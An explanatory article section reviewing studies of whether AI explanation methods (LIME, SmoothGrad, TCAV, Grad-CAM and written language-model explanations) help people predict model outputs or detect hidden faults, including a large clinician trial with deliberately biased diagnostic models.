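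In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In the other version, students saw an input and the network's prediction, and predicted its output for an altered copy of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose the cases so that the network was right in half of them, because otherwise students could have scored well just by giving the true answer.

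| Data | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of personal data | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 point | −8.6 to +10.6 |

LIME helped with the table but had no detectable effect on the reviews, probably because a table has the same columns for every person. A student who learns from one explanation that education raises the prediction can apply this to the next person, but a word that mattered in one review may never appear again.

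The result for the table is tentative. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on both kinds of data, and LIME on the table was the only clear success among the ten combinations. If no method had any effect and the ten tests were independent, at least one would still show a result this strong about 13% of the time. Students also saw the same material twice, and no group saw it twice without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gain.

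One failure shows why word weights can be hard to use. The network rated the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the altered copy, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human", and the network switched to negative. LIME had listed all three original words, but with weights below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91. A student who read those numbers would reasonably expect the prediction to stay positive. LIME had measured only the effect of removing words, so none of its copies contained "devoid".

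Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating for both kinds of data, 5.36 for the table and 4.78 for the reviews. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. For the reviews, an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A small link is still possible, but developers can't find out whether explanations work by asking people to rate them.

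### Faults that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the situation the founding studies left out. They trained image networks to rely on one of three spurious features: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the feature, they added it to pictures from other classes. They called a network faulty if its prediction switched to the feature's class for more than 85% of these pictures, and sound if this happened for fewer than 10% for every feature and class.

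They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network that recognised dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious features. Each condition used either just the predictions, as a control, or explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions. SmoothGrad makes a heat map by averaging pixel gradients over noisy copies of the picture. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user has defined with example pictures. Influence functions list the training pictures that affected a prediction most.

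The table gives the median recommendation in each condition.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the faulty network only when they had both a warning and TCAV explanations. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible fault that someone already suspects, but do not reveal an unknown one.

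The heat maps did help somewhat, though. People who saw SmoothGrad maps without a warning gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group, and still gave the sound network a 4. However, 3 is the middle of the scale and would probably not stop anyone from using the faulty network. Without a warning, influence functions lowered the ratings of both networks equally, so they didn't help people tell the two apart.

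Measurements of the maps suggest why people struggled. Heat maps usually marked the tag when a picture contained it, but they often did so for sound networks as well. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that is close to zero for unrelated pictures. For the dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one. A viewer who noticed heat on the tag could not have known which of the two networks relied on it. All the heat-map methods they tried also performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

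The study did not include LIME or Grad-CAM, so its figures do not apply directly to either. But it offers a lesson for any feature attribution, which can only mark what is in the input. A developer who never examines a picture with the tag will never see the tag highlighted. The doctor and nurse classifier was an easier case because the researchers examined pictures that contained the faces it relied on.

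### Clinicians and a biased model

The largest of these tests used Grad-CAM. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants were given descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

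Participants first assessed two patients without help, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. They did not know which model was which. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The trial's registration, available on the website Syfrah, identifies the explanations as Grad-CAM heat maps, which appeared whenever the model's score for a diagnosis was above 50 out of 100.

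Each biased model had one of three faults. It always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of at least 30, or of COPD when the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model, and the table shows how their accuracy changed when they used one.

| Model | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
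|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | none | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model harmed clinicians' performance far more than the standard model improved it, and the heat maps did not clearly reduce the harm. With the biased model, participants who saw the maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.2. The maps could therefore have prevented more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. Even on the most favourable reading, clinicians with heat maps and a biased model did worse than they had with no model.

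This happened even though the maps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A heat map can only mark the bones, so to recognise the fault, a clinician had to notice that the heat was in the wrong place, work out that bone density was a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. The filter was probably even harder to recognise, because it changed the whole X-ray and a map had no specific location to mark. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them.

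A smaller study also found that an explanation added little to the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The surgeons always went through the three conditions in the same order, so it could also have come from looking at the scan again.

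Heat maps can make people better at recognising things in pictures. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) asked participants to check a network's labels for blurred photographs. Blur also distorts the heat map, and the researchers had developed a way to correct the map. With slightly blurred photographs, participants made labelling errors in 18.2% of cases with the distorted maps and 9.5% with the corrected ones. Their confidence was 75.4% with the distorted maps and 82.8% with the corrected ones. A map that points to the right object helps people identify it, but that is an easier task than finding out that a model has learned the wrong rule.

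### What users say they prefer

Much of the research in medicine collects opinions instead of measuring performance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only 8 of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians found Grad-CAM's explanations understandable and trustworthy. A survey can't show whether the explanations would improve their decisions.

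*Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* compared LIME and Grad-CAM directly by showing both to 26 medical experts, using chest X-rays of pneumonia and CT scans of COVID-19. Most of the experts preferred Grad-CAM, but they wanted more accurate maps and more detail on why the system had treated certain areas as important. Their answers were neutral on whether the explanations had increased their trust in AI.

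Another of the eight studies in the review randomly assigned 118 people to LIME, another heat-map method called LRP, or counterfactual pictures, which show how an image would have to change to get another label. People who saw the counterfactuals scored significantly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts. Satisfaction is also a poor guide if Hase and Bansal's results hold more widely, and higher trust would be the wrong outcome if the model had a hidden fault.

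### When the explanation is a text

A written explanation is easier to read than a heat map or a list of weights, which may be part of the danger. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) cites research suggesting that a language interface makes an AI system seem more human, so people rely on it more. Hong and Roth's experiment fits this concern, because language models' explanations raised the 28 participants' confidence much more than their accuracy.

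*Fool Me Once?* compared written and visual explanations of chest X-rays by how much they improved the performance of people working with an AI system. Some of the system's advice and some of the explanations were wrong.

Whether explanations helped or harmed depended heavily on whether they were correct in the same cases as the advice. If wrong advice comes with a wrong explanation, a practitioner who spots the error in the explanation has a reason to reject the advice. Explanations do harm when only one of the two is correct. An accurate description of an X-ray can make a wrong diagnosis based on it more believable, and a wrong explanation can lead the practitioner to reject correct advice.

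Showing a text explanation and a heat map together might make some errors easier to spot, because the reader can check one against the other. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the map highlights the right shoulder, one of the two must be misleading.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in 2026, compared different styles of written explanation. It randomly divided 101 physicians into four groups for a set of radiology cases. A control group of 24 had no help from a language model. The others saw the model's standard output (24), a comparison of several possible diagnoses (30) or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (23). Because one group saw the standard output, the experiment could separate the effect of a particular style from the effect of the advice itself.

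In experiments like this, an improvement in average accuracy can hide over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice too often. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without an explanation, doctors accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With a persuasive explanation, they accept 95% and 60%. If doctors are right whenever they reject a wrong answer, and wrong whenever they reject a right one, their overall accuracy rises from 76% to 84%. But in the 20 cases where the model is wrong, their accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. An experimenter who reports only the average would recommend the explanations, and a hospital whose model made more mistakes than the one tested could be worse off with them. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting results for the standard and biased models separately.

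### How each format misleads

Viewers of a heat map have to work out for themselves why the highlighted areas mattered, and they tend to choose whichever reason seems sensible. They also can't assume that a network relies on the same parts of a picture as they would. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with records of where people had looked to answer 1,374 questions about pictures, and found a rank correlation of only 0.136, which is better than chance but weak.

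LIME's lists give each word a weight, but they also leave the reader to turn the words into a story about the text. If the words are obviously irrelevant, like "Posting" and "Host", the reader can't find a sensible story and becomes suspicious. If they are "funny" and "moment", the reader will easily find one, whether or not the network combined the words that way.

A written explanation states a reason, so the reader may not look for another. The biased model predicted pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or over, and its heat map partly highlighted the bones, which an attentive clinician could have noticed. A language model with the same bias might write that a cloudy area in the right lung suggests pneumonia. The clinician would then look at the right lung, perhaps find something cloudy, and have no reason to think about age. Checking the sentence against the X-ray can show that it is false,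 but if the cloudy area is there, the check will only make the clinician more confident. To discover the influence of age, someone would have to change the patient's age and run the model again.

These studies are not enough to rank the three methods. The husky experiment measured stated trust, Hase and Bansal measured people's predictions of a model's output, and Jabbour and colleagues measured diagnoses. The participants ranged from crowd workers to hospital doctors. The faults also differed in difficulty, since a model's reliance on snow is much easier to spot than its reliance on a patient's age. *Fool Me Once?* compared text and heat maps on the same task, but only for chest X-rays. A fair comparison would give randomly chosen groups different explanations of the same model's answers, include a group that sees only the answers, and plant faults without telling the participants. Jabbour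 and colleagues' trial had most of this design and lacked only a group shown LIME's superpixels and a group shown written explanations.
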